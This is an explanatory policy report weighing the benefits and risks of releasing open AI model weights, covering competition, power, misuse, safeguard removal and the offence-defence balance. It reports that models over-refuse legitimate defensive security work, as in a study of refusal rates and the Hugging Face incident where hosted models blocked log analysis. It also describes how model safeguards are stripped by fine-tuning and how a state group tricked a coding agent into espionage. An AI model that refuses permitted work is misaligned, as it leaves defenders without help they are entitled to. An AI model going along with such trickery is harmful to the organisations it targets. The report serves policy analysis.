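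The leading closed companies have also kept most of the revenue. On Vercel's gateway, the four largest took 89% of spending in July 2026. Anthropic took 65% with 30% of the tokens, because its average price was 4.4 times that of all other developers. Customers there can switch models by changing one line of code, so many seem to think the expensive models are worth the money. On OpenRouter, the top four American developers' share of traffic fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. But *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* estimates that their traffic still grew nearly fortyfold, because the whole market expanded so quickly.

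Customers can gain from competition even if the leading firms keep most of their revenue. The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% in July, entirely because customers moved work to cheaper models. Some of these were closed models, such as GPT-5-Nano, so open models account for only part of the drop. Over a longer period, Demirer and colleagues found that prices for models as capable as the best of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold by late 2025. Better chips and software probably contributed to that decline too, as did rivalry among the closed companies.

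### Dispersed power

Customers can use a hosted model only as long as the provider and its government allow it. In June 2026, an export-control suspension cut off Anthropic's customers from Claude Fable 5 for three weeks. After the model returned on 1 July, usage on Vercel's gateway soon reached its earlier level, but nine out of ten teams using the model that month were new to it. A company that had downloaded an open model could have kept running it throughout such a suspension.

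Having a copy of one model doesn't give people much influence over the next. Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training a new general-purpose model at $10 million to $100 million in 2023, and cited a projection of $1 billion to $10 billion in the coming years. The few organisations that can afford this choose the training data, what the model should be good at and whether to publish it. If they stop releasing weights, everyone else is left with models that gradually go out of date.

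Nagle and Yue found that every heavily used model on OpenRouter, open or closed, came from a company rather than a university, a non-profit or an individual. Use of open models is also concentrated. Dunivin found that Qwen accounted for half of the open-weight choices in papers that relied on one model family.

Release can also strengthen the company that publishes the weights. The company can use outsiders' improvements and, as Seger and colleagues point out, hire engineers who already know its tools. Foster reports that critics use the term "open washing" for claims of openness that help cement the power of leading AI firms.

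Whether open weights "democratise" AI depends partly on what the word means. Seger and colleagues distinguish four things that people might want to share more widely:

- **Development.** More people can study and modify a model, so open weights help most here, although few can train a new one from scratch.
- **Use.** Outsiders can adapt a model to more needs, but most people also require a simple app or website.
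- **Profits.** Users keep more of what they earn with a free model. Large companies can still profit from outsiders' unpaid work.
- **Governance.** Open weights do least to give the public a say in decisions about AI. Even the decision to release a model usually belongs to the company alone.

The argument that releasing weights disperses power is convincing for existing models. Once the weights are released, no single company can decide who may run them or for what purpose, though users still need hardware that other companies sell and governments can restrict. But the power to create new models remains with a small number of developers.

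### Could other arrangements provide the same benefits?

Seger and colleagues accept that open release had done more good than harm up to 2023. But they expect some future models to be too dangerous to release, at least at first, and urge developers to look for safer ways to get the same benefits. The table lists some of their proposals and what each would not provide.

| Aim | Alternative to release | Limitation |
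|---|---|---|
| Research | A research API that gives approved scientists more control than ordinary customers have, or a download for selected groups | The developer may choose who gets access, and a download can leak |
| Finding flaws | Outside testers before launch, or rewards for people who report safety problems | Testers may see only the model's replies |
| New products | Add-ons that connect a hosted model to other services, or weights for businesses that have passed a background check | The developer can turn applicants away |
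| Sharing profits and control | Taxes on AI profits, citizens' assemblies, public representatives on company boards, or regulation | Companies or governments have to agree |

These methods had already been tried. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its launch. OpenAI also invited the public to report problems with ChatGPT and offered $20,000 in API credit as prizes. It received more than 1,500 submissions but learned of few safety problems that its own testers hadn't already found.

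People can also benefit from AI without using it themselves. Seger and colleagues give the example of a drug-discovery system that could also help design poisons. A small group of approved scientists could run it, and patients everywhere could use the resulting medicines.

Defenders of release can reply that research requiring a developer's permission isn't fully independent. The developer might favour friendly scientists or refuse access for a study that could embarrass it. Seger and colleagues recognise this and suggest that an independent body could decide who gets access. A limited download may also leak, as Meta's first LLaMA model did. The public would then face the risks of a release, while law-abiding businesses might still avoid the leaked copy.

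These alternatives also do little for people who want a permanent copy, offline use or a choice of competing hosts. They replace the research benefits of release better than they replace the benefits for access, competition and dispersed power.

The benefits of release also depend on whether the alternatives exist. Seger and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that sufficiently complete access for outside researchers was still more of a hope than a reality. If a developer publishes a model and nobody would otherwise have offered such access, the research that follows counts as a benefit of the release. A government that could require developers to provide a research API can compare release with that option, even if no such API exists yet.

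### The argument from national influence

Some supporters of open weights worry about which country's models the world will use. They argue that developers everywhere will build on the best open models they can get, and that the country supplying those models will gain influence over technical standards, business relationships and the values that models express. In their view, if American companies keep their weights private, the world will build on Chinese models, so the United States should want its companies to publish them.

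The US government adopted a version of this argument in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. It called for leading American open models that reflect American values, and said that open models could become global standards in business and research. It left release decisions to developers, but proposed helping startups and academics obtain computing power and encouraging smaller businesses to adopt open models.

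China has also made open AI a national policy. In August 2025, its cabinet, the State Council, issued guidelines for spreading AI through the economy. The guidelines called for open-source projects with international influence and encouraged universities to give students credit for contributing to such projects.

Some evidence suggests that use of Chinese open models is growing. DeepSeek's share of the tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from under 1% in April 2026 to a quarter in July. In Dunivin's study, Chinese models made up about 60% of the open-weight choices in papers that relied on one model family.

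However, much of this scientific use came from China. After adjusting for factors such as research field and date, Dunivin estimated that 37% of the 2026 papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open model, compared with 9% of papers with no visible link to China. Papers without such a link used other open models about twice as often as Chinese ones, at 18.5%. These figures may miss a recent shift towards Chinese models, because changes in researchers' habits can take months to appear in published papers.

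Publishing American weights also doesn't guarantee that people will use them. Only 0.7% of the single-family papers in Dunivin's data for 2026 used OpenAI's gpt-oss, compared with 22% for Qwen. An American release has to be better or more convenient than the alternatives to win users from Chinese developers. Hosted models can spread American technology too, and Anthropic's large share of spending suggests that closed models still have considerable influence.

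Another objection is that releasing open weights is a weak way to gain influence. A foreign company that has downloaded an American model can keep using it after a diplomatic dispute and can fine-tune it to express different values. The developer has more control over customers who depend on hosted access. Chinese developers can also download American weights and learn from them, so a release intended to keep the United States ahead may help its main rival catch up.

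Users in other countries may care little whether the United States or China leads in open models. How much a Kenyan software company gains from another American release depends on whether the model does something useful that Qwen or DeepSeek can't.

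## The societal risks: misuse, lost monitoring and irreversibility

When a company publishes a model's weights, it can't choose who uses them. Critics of release worry mainly that some people will use the model to harm others. Their argument has four premises:

1. The model can help someone do serious harm.
2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
3. Nobody can monitor how people use their copies or take the copies back.
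4. Some people will do harm with the model that they could not have done without it.

If all four are true, the release adds harm that the developer can neither see nor stop. Strong evidence shows that people can remove safeguards and that nobody can recall copies. It is much harder to establish how dangerous a particular model is and how much harm its release adds.

### What open models can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that models do better than scientists with PhDs at answering open-ended questions about biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment went wrong. They score up to 60% above AISI's expert baseline on the open-ended questions. In 2025, models also began to complete cybersecurity tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience.

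These results make it plausible that a model could help someone do serious harm, but they don't show that it could enable a beginner to make a weapon, which also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. The best models on AISI's cyber tests have always been closed, so the danger from open models depends partly on how quickly they catch up.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. The stronger, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. On 70 separate cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack simulated computer networks. AISI estimates that one 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released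 just under seven months before it. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026 it found that the best open models since January had trailed closed ones by four months on average. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that this gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the leading open model in October 2026 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's separate index for cyber ability.

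| What the test measured | Date of result | Open model | Delay behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cyber tasks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Separate cyber tasks | July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Simulated network attacks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber index | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| General ability | May 2026 | Best models since January | 4 months on average |

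The cyber figures come from different tests, so they don't show whether the gap grew between July and October. The simulated networks also had no human defenders, and AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. The newsletter Interconnects similarly complains that general comparisons give models simple standard tools instead of the software they were trained to use.

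Open models that are only a few months behind closed ones can be much less capable if closed models improve suddenly. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI doesn't claim to know whether open models will make similar jumps. The Decoder reports that when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, it set a record for open models but was far behind the leading American models at attacking software. K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping.

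AISI values the delay because it gives defenders time to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards.

### Removing a model's safeguards

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers used some further training to remove the model's refusals and see what it could do without them. The retrained model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

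Most people who want a model without safeguards don't have to make one themselves. Tse and colleagues explain that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for models that don't refuse requests. That number doesn't measure how many people use them for harm, because some users just dislike refusals of harmless questions.

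Developers can also weaken safeguards by accident. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model on homework answers to make a tutoring app. The training data is harmless, but the model may become more willing to give a distressed teenager dangerous advice. The company won't notice if it tests only how well the app teaches algebra. If it had fine-tuned a hosted model instead, the provider could at least have kept its own filters running.

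#### Can developers filter the training data?

Defenders of release can reply that developers should keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. If a model never learned how to grow a pathogen, removing its refusals won't enable it to explain how. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted later harmful training far better than models given safeguards only after their initial training. In those studies, filtering didn't make the models worse at unrelated tasks.

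A model whose training data was filtered can still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. Researchers also don't know which training texts produce which abilities, so developers can't be sure what to remove.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that cutting back on risky data isn't enough. The company used only about half of several biology datasets to train the model, but Wallace and colleagues found that it did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. A stricter filter might have had more effect, but it could also have made the model less useful to biologists. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that removing a model's knowledge of virology could hinder scientists who fight disease. Filtering is probably even harder for cybersecurity, since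 a programmer needs to understand a flaw to fix it.

Tse and colleagues describe several other measures:

| Measure | How it works | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant training | The developer trains the model so that removing its safeguards takes much more work | Researchers have not yet made it reliable |
| Unlearning | The developer trains a finished model to lose dangerous knowledge | It may hide the knowledge instead of erasing it, and a little further training can bring it back |
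| Withheld modules | The developer puts selected abilities in a separate part of the model and doesn't publish that part | Researchers have shown this only at small scale |
| Accompanying filters | A second program checks requests and replies | Users can switch it off, though it helps prevent accidents |
| Hidden marks in the weights | Investigators can trace an altered copy to its source | People can remove the marks with some effort |
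| Staged release | Selected testers get access first, and the public gets the weights later | The developer loses control at the last stage |

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Selected security firms tested the model first, then more people got hosted access, and Z.AI published the weights only after it finished its safety evaluations. A developer can still cancel such a release if testers find something alarming. The other measures in the table may slow down a determined attacker, but none can yet replace control over access.

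### No monitoring and no recall

In 2026, Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons. According to CBS News, the company banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards.

Both sides can use this case. It shows that people misuse closed models too. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, because users can get around a provider's safeguards. Bernardi and colleagues add that someone might steal or leak a closed model's weights. A fair comparison of open and closed models therefore includes the ways closed models fail.

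But Anthropic could respond only because it could see what its users were doing, which the developer of a downloaded model usually can't do. For the same reason, comparing the number of known incidents involving open and closed models is misleading, since much misuse of open models may never be discovered or reported.

The cost of hardware prevents some of this hidden misuse, since few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 privately. Tse and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the risk from the largest open models, but hardware costs don't provide the same protection against misuse of smaller models.

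#### Why irreversibility matters

Being unable to recall a model is harmful only because it increases the damage from mistakes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a dangerous ability its developer failed to detect, and that criminals would use this ability to cause $10 million of damage a month. If the developer offers only hosted access and notices the problem after one month, it can withdraw the model, so the expected damage is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. If it has published the weights and the copies remain useful to criminals for two years, the expected damage is 1% of $240 million, or $2.4 million.

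Testing before release can't remove this problem, because people find new ways to use a model afterwards. They may connect it to better software or train it on data that the developer didn't have.

How long old copies of a released model stay dangerous depends on the harm. A model that can break into today's software becomes less dangerous as companies fix the flaws it exploits, but one that could guide someone through making a pathogen might stay dangerous for decades, even after much better models appear. Irreversibility also matters less if people already have an equally capable model.

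Unintended flaws, such as a bias or a security weakness, are also hard to correct in every copy of a released model. Suppose 1,000 companies build products on a flawed open model and 700 install the developer's correction within a month. The customers of the other 300 remain exposed, and the developer may not know who those companies are.

A closed model can spread a flaw just as widely, though its provider can correct it centrally. But Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to produce more varied products because developers can customise them more, and varied products should be less likely to all fail together. Neither they nor Tse and colleagues count how often shared flaws have caused harm, so this risk is plausible but nobody has measured it well.

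### Marginal risk

Even if a model can help with something terrible, its release may add little danger. A terrorist who gets a fact from an open model could perhaps have found it on Wikipedia. The harm that a release adds to what people could already do is its marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps:

1. **Threat.** Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources?
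2. **Existing risk.** How much of this harm can people do without open models?
3. **Existing defences.** What already prevents or limits it?
4. **Added risk.** What evidence is there that open models make it worse despite those defences?
5. **New defences.** How easily could society respond to the added risk?
6. **Uncertainty.** What does the assessment assume, and what remains unknown?

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Those six didn't by themselves show that open models add risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

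The steps aren't enough for a developer to decide whether to release a model, because they leave out the benefits. They also miss any kind of misuse that nobody has thought of.

#### Sexual images made without consent

Some people use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues describe the perpetrators as mostly individuals and online groups, who target people they know and public figures.

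People used Photoshop for this abuse long before open image models existed, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging app Telegram had used older machine-learning techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Victims had some protection because social media platforms could remove the images and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinated removals across platforms. But perpetrators could still share images on small anonymous sites or in encrypted chats.

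Open image models made the problem worse. People can fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and once someone shares the altered model, others need little skill to use it. Providers of closed models can block such requests, but users of open models can easily get around blocks. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents that caused clear harm. Bernardi and colleagues count AI-generated images of child sexual abuse among the harms that open models have already caused.

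New defences are difficult because many image models run on a phone or laptop. Kapoor and colleagues don't think anyone can stop these models from spreading, but they think platforms can remove versions made specifically for this abuse. When they wrote in early 2024, legislators were proposing penalties, but it wasn't clear how well those would work. Safeguards in future models wouldn't affect the models people already had.

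This is the strongest evidence for the misuse argument because it includes real victims and a clear reason why open models made the abuse easier. But it supports a narrower conclusion than critics sometimes want. It dates from 2023 or earlier and concerns open image models as a group. It doesn't show how much harm one more image model would add when abusers already have several, and it is of little use for judging text-only models.

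#### Biological weapons

The usual worry about biological weapons is that a model could help a beginner make a known pathogen. OpenAI similarly rates a model's danger in biology as "High" if it gives beginners meaningful help they couldn't otherwise get.

Much of the relevant information is already public. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models didn't significantly improve people's access to such information compared with the internet alone. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to do the laboratory work. Companies that make DNA to order can also hinder an attacker by checking orders for dangerous sequences. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for more rigorous checks, which would defend against misuse of both open and closed models.

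The 2024 studies now offer little reassurance because models have improved greatly since then, and AISI's results suggest that they can help with practical laboratory problems as well as facts. But high test scores don't show that a beginner could follow a model's advice successfully. A more direct experiment would give some beginners an open model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do at harmless laboratory work. OpenAI didn't do this for gpt-oss and tested only what the model could answer.

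The evidence is therefore much weaker than for image abuse, although the possible harm is much greater. The lack of a known attack with an open model doesn't rule out a real risk, because an attack that happens once in 50 years on average would probably not occur in the first few years.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's test was an unusually thorough attempt to measure marginal risk before a release. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They removed gpt-oss's refusals, then trained it further to be as capable as possible, separately for biology and cybersecurity.

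They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, they also compared them with results from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's open-weight models.

| Comparison | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| With o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the rest; about equal on average in four outside tests | No better on any test |
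| With other open models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not tested |
| With human experts | Better on some written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols | No human scores; solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints |

It isn't enough to test a model only as released. On a set of written questions about biological threats, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused to answer, but the altered version scored higher than the experts.

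Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could do in biology but didn't advance it significantly. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The researchers acknowledge the test's weaknesses. Real attackers might get more out of gpt-oss with better data or software, so the test may understate its abilities. The researchers also didn't give the rival open models the same extra training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous in comparison than it was. Most of the biology questions were harmless substitutes for the real tasks, so nobody can say exactly how the scores translate into danger.

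OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, so outside review was important. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR's table lists eight as implemented, and METR considered that OpenAI had only partly addressed another, which METR had marked as urgent. METR had also asked for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them.

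METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published review. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, though it removed one passage about an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper. OpenAI hadn't asked METR whether to release the weights. The review is good evidence that OpenAI took the testing seriously, but outsiders don't know the thresholds, so they can't check whether gpt-oss was safely below them.

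### When small increases add up

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against a "moving target", because it compared the model with whatever else was available at the time. If every developer does this, each can truthfully say its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, while the total danger keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend that developers consider a model's total risk as well as its marginal risk.

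Epoch AI's index of general ability shows how this could happen. The table lists five of the open-weight models it has scored.

| Model | Release | Score | Increase over the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 142.2 | – |
| Qwen3-235B (updated version) | July 2025 | 145.8 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
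| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 3.4 |

Epoch gives each score an uncertainty range several points wide. Each model's range overlaps with that of the model above it in the table, so a developer could argue each time that its model was hardly different. But the ranges for the first and last models don't overlap. The score rose by 9.4 points in 11 months, more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

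These scores show that OpenAI's comparison soon went out of date. In August 2025, the company could point out that gpt-oss was mostly weaker than the closed o3. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6 had a higher general score than o3, so a new open model at o3's level would no longer have looked unusual. The scores measure general ability, not danger, and they don't show that any of the five releases caused harm.

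Comparing a release with existing models still makes sense for a single developer. If Moonshot has already published a model, Alibaba can't prevent misuse of that model by withholding a similar one. But every developer can make the same argument, and each release gives the next developer a new model to compare with. A government that can set rules for all developers has to consider the combined effect of their releases.

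One solution is for developers to compare their model with others but also set a fixed limit. They would have to withhold a model that crossed it, for example by being able to guide a beginner through making a pathogen. Tse and colleagues recommend stopping a release when a model crosses such a limit, and regularly reviewing whether a series of small increases has changed what is safe to release. A limit helps only if developers test for it honestly and let outsiders see where it is. METR criticized gpt-oss on this point.

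Limiting what developers release also won't keep an ability rare forever, because training gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues note that the computing for GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more organisations can afford to train a dangerous model, it becomes harder to stop all of them from publishing one. Bernardi and colleagues therefore urge societies to prepare for the harm as well as try to restrict the models.

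Tse and colleagues argue that a model too dangerous for one society may be tolerable for another that has prepared better defences. For instance, a model that helps people design dangerous DNA would be less of a threat if every DNA supplier checked its orders.

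## Whether open weights help defenders more than attackers

Some AI abilities are useful for both attack and defence. Suppose a newly released model can find a flaw in the software that hospitals use to book appointments. The release prevents a break-in if the software's maker finds the flaw first and the hospitals install a fix, but it helps to cause one if a criminal finds the flaw first. Whether the ability counts as a benefit or a risk therefore depends on whether defenders or attackers make better use of it.

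The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the relative advantage between attackers and defenders the offence-defence balance. If a release shifts the balance towards defence, harm becomes rarer and less severe, even though some attackers use the model too.

### The argument for release

Supporters who think that releasing weights favours defence rely on three premises:

1. Attackers will get capable models whether or not a particular developer releases one.
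2. Many defenders can't get comparable models, or can't use them freely, unless someone publishes the weights.
3. Many independent defenders with a good model will find and fix more weaknesses than attackers can exploit.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists factors that determine whether publishing AI research reduces misuse. The paper appeared after OpenAI had held back GPT-2, and it includes model weights among the things a researcher might publish.

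| Factor | When publication favours defenders |
|---|---|
| Getting it anyway | Attackers would have obtained the same thing without publication, and defenders would not |
| Ability to use it | Defenders have the skills and equipment to apply it, while attackers still lack something they need |
| People working on a fix | Publication brings in many more of them |
| Existence of a fix | A fairly small change removes the weakness |
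| Spreading the fix | One organisation can install it for everyone, or users adopt it readily |

These factors cover only security. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publication can be worthwhile even if it increases misuse, because it may have other benefits.

### Would attackers get a capable model anyway?

Keeping weights private doesn't stop all attackers from using capable models. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had tricked its coding agent into spying on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, though only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

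Most attackers have fewer resources than a government. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, because publication makes the most difference to people who can use something but couldn't have produced it. For weights, these are people who can run a model but can't afford to train one. A spy agency might build or steal a comparable model, while a small ransomware gang may have to wait until someone publishes one.

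The first premise also depends on how good the model is. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, it completed the 32-step simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In another test, the models tried to exploit 41 flaws in V8, a program that runs code from websites. K3 never ran code of its choosing, the most serious outcome, whereas the best closed models did so about 20 times on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help.

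Even after K3's release, publishing a model as good as the best closed ones would therefore have given many attackers something new. Supporters can reply that another developer would soon have published such a model. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and ask what they would want everyone in their field to do. That rule is sensible for a field that can agree on common standards, but harder to follow for a company that expects foreign competitors to publish regardless of what it decides.

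### Do defenders lack good models?

Defenders who depend on hosted access can lose it suddenly, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that an export-control order applied only to foreign users, but Anthropic couldn't quickly separate them from Americans, so it cut off everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

Hosted models can also refuse legitimate security work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests that students made while defending computer systems in an American college competition. The three models tested refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software and 43.8% of those about making a system harder to attack. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the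 others, possibly because attackers often make the same claim.

The open-weight model in the study, Meta's Llama 3.3, refused 6.6% of requests, compared with 10.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 19.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three models date from 2024, so current refusal rates may differ. The gap reflects how the developers trained their models as much as whether they published the weights, since a company could also train a hosted model that rarely refuses. However, a defender who holds the weights can remove unwanted refusals, which a customer of a hosted model can't do.

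*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that defenders also need hardware, which limits most people who run models themselves to small ones. Renting a large open model is more affordable. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, and the two models got about equally far. Attackers can also benefit from the lower price.

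The second premise is weakest when applied to large technology companies. Shevlane and Dafoe note that Facebook, for example, employs many AI researchers and could probably work out a defence without anyone else's publication. Release matters more to a regional hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, but these defenders tend to have the least time and equipment to use a new model.

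### Hugging Face's response in July 2026

After the July 2026 break-in, which OpenAI (2026) later linked to a test of its own models, Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. It wanted to use AI to work out what had happened.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyze records of the attack with leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face didn't name the models, but CBS News identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and used it to reconstruct the order of events, identify the passwords and other credentials that the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours, when it would usually take days. Because the model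 ran locally, the attacker's data and the credentials in the records also stayed inside the company.

This case supports the second premise, because a hosted model's safeguards blocked a legitimate defender during an emergency, and the defender did the work with an open-weight model instead. In the study by Campbell and colleagues, models refused none of the students' requests to analyse logs, so a test with milder material can miss this problem.

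But nobody compared GLM-5.2 with other models on the same records. Commey points out that we can't tell from this case how often providers block legitimate work, how long exceptions take, or how much GLM-5.2 contributed to the result. A hosted model might have done the analysis faster or more accurately if its provider had allowed it. Hugging Face's own estimate that it saved several days is based on its usual pace, not on a comparison with another model.

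The case also provides little evidence about the other two premises. The attacking models belonged to OpenAI, so the break-in doesn't show how much open weights help attackers. GLM-5.2 analysed an attack that had already happened, which is different from finding and fixing flaws before anyone exploits them. Since GLM-5.2 was already public, its success doesn't show that defenders need the weights of a more powerful model.

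People drew different lessons from the incident. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's chief adviser on AI, saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to provide them.

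Hugging Face is more cautious in its disclosure. It says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready to run on their own machines. This is a better reading of the evidence than Sacks's. The incident revealed one drawback of the safeguards, but to support his conclusion Sacks would also need to know how many attacks they prevent.

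Defenders could also avoid such a lockout without a general release. Commey suggests that providers could give identified emergency responders special access, with isolated workspaces and records for later review. An organisation could also keep a private model on its own machines. Both options require an agreement before the emergency, which a small organisation might not have. Special access would also become dangerous if an attacker stole a responder's account.

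### From finding flaws to fixing them

Finding a software flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. Commey explains that developers have to check the patch, or correction to the program, and users then have to install it. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If so, having more people search for flaws would mostly add to the number waiting to be fixed.

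Having more defenders helps if they also do the slower work, such as testing patches. The maintainer of a small accounting program knows which changes would break it and can test a patch better than an AI company that has never used it. Commey expects independent maintainers to cover programs, languages and local settings that a central team would miss, but he found no measurements of how much protection this adds. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI, ranks them and passes them to defenders. The announcement didn't include figures on how quickly defenders had fixed the flaws.

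Attackers have an advantage at this stage, since they need only one attack to succeed, while defenders have to guard against every attack. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) raises this objection to releasing weights and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers have the advantage, at least in the short term.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) offers some evidence against the view that AI must always favour the attacker. It tested AI agents in live contests in which they attacked their opponents' systems and defended their own. When a defence counted only if the system also stayed available, the agents' success at defending wasn't significantly different from their success at breaking in. That doesn't prove the two were equal. The contests also gave both sides the same constraints, whereas a real company may have thousands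 of machines to protect, some too old to update.

Many organisations could also protect themselves without an advanced model. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the AI-run attacks seen so far have exploited familiar weaknesses, such as missing patches and default passwords. An open model could help an understaffed office deal with these problems, but only if someone there sets it to work, and attackers can use the same model before that happens.

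### Software patches and vaccines

A group of technology companies opposed premature restrictions on open models in Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). The companies concede that developers lose control of weights after releasing them. But they argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models, and that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities.

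Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later, according to The Indian Express. In his post for Anthropic, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but he disagreed that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, for example, he wrote that a sufficiently capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon. He said defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

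The letter and Amodei disagree less than it seems. The letter doesn't use the word "necessarily" or compare what attackers and defenders gain. Its argument about defenders concerns cybersecurity, so it could be right even if Amodei is right about biological viruses.

Defenders benefit from having the same model as attackers only if it helps them build a defence. It often does in software, because a model that can find a flaw may also be able to write the patch. Shevlane and Dafoe give nuclear weapons as a counterexample. A design for a centrifuge, which enriches uranium, helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better bunker. Similarly, instructions for making a virus more infectious don't produce millions of doses of vaccine.

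Shevlane and Dafoe's examples also show how much harder some fixes are to spread than others:

| Weakness | Possible fix | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | A patch, often ready within weeks | Few obstacles if the program updates itself |
| A lock system whose master key can be worked out from an ordinary key | A different lock system | Someone has to change the locks in every building |
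| People trust a familiar voice, which AI can imitate | Software that detects fake voices, or new habits | Detection may require monitoring calls, and trusting voices is useful |
| People have no immunity to a new virus | A vaccine or treatment | Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine |

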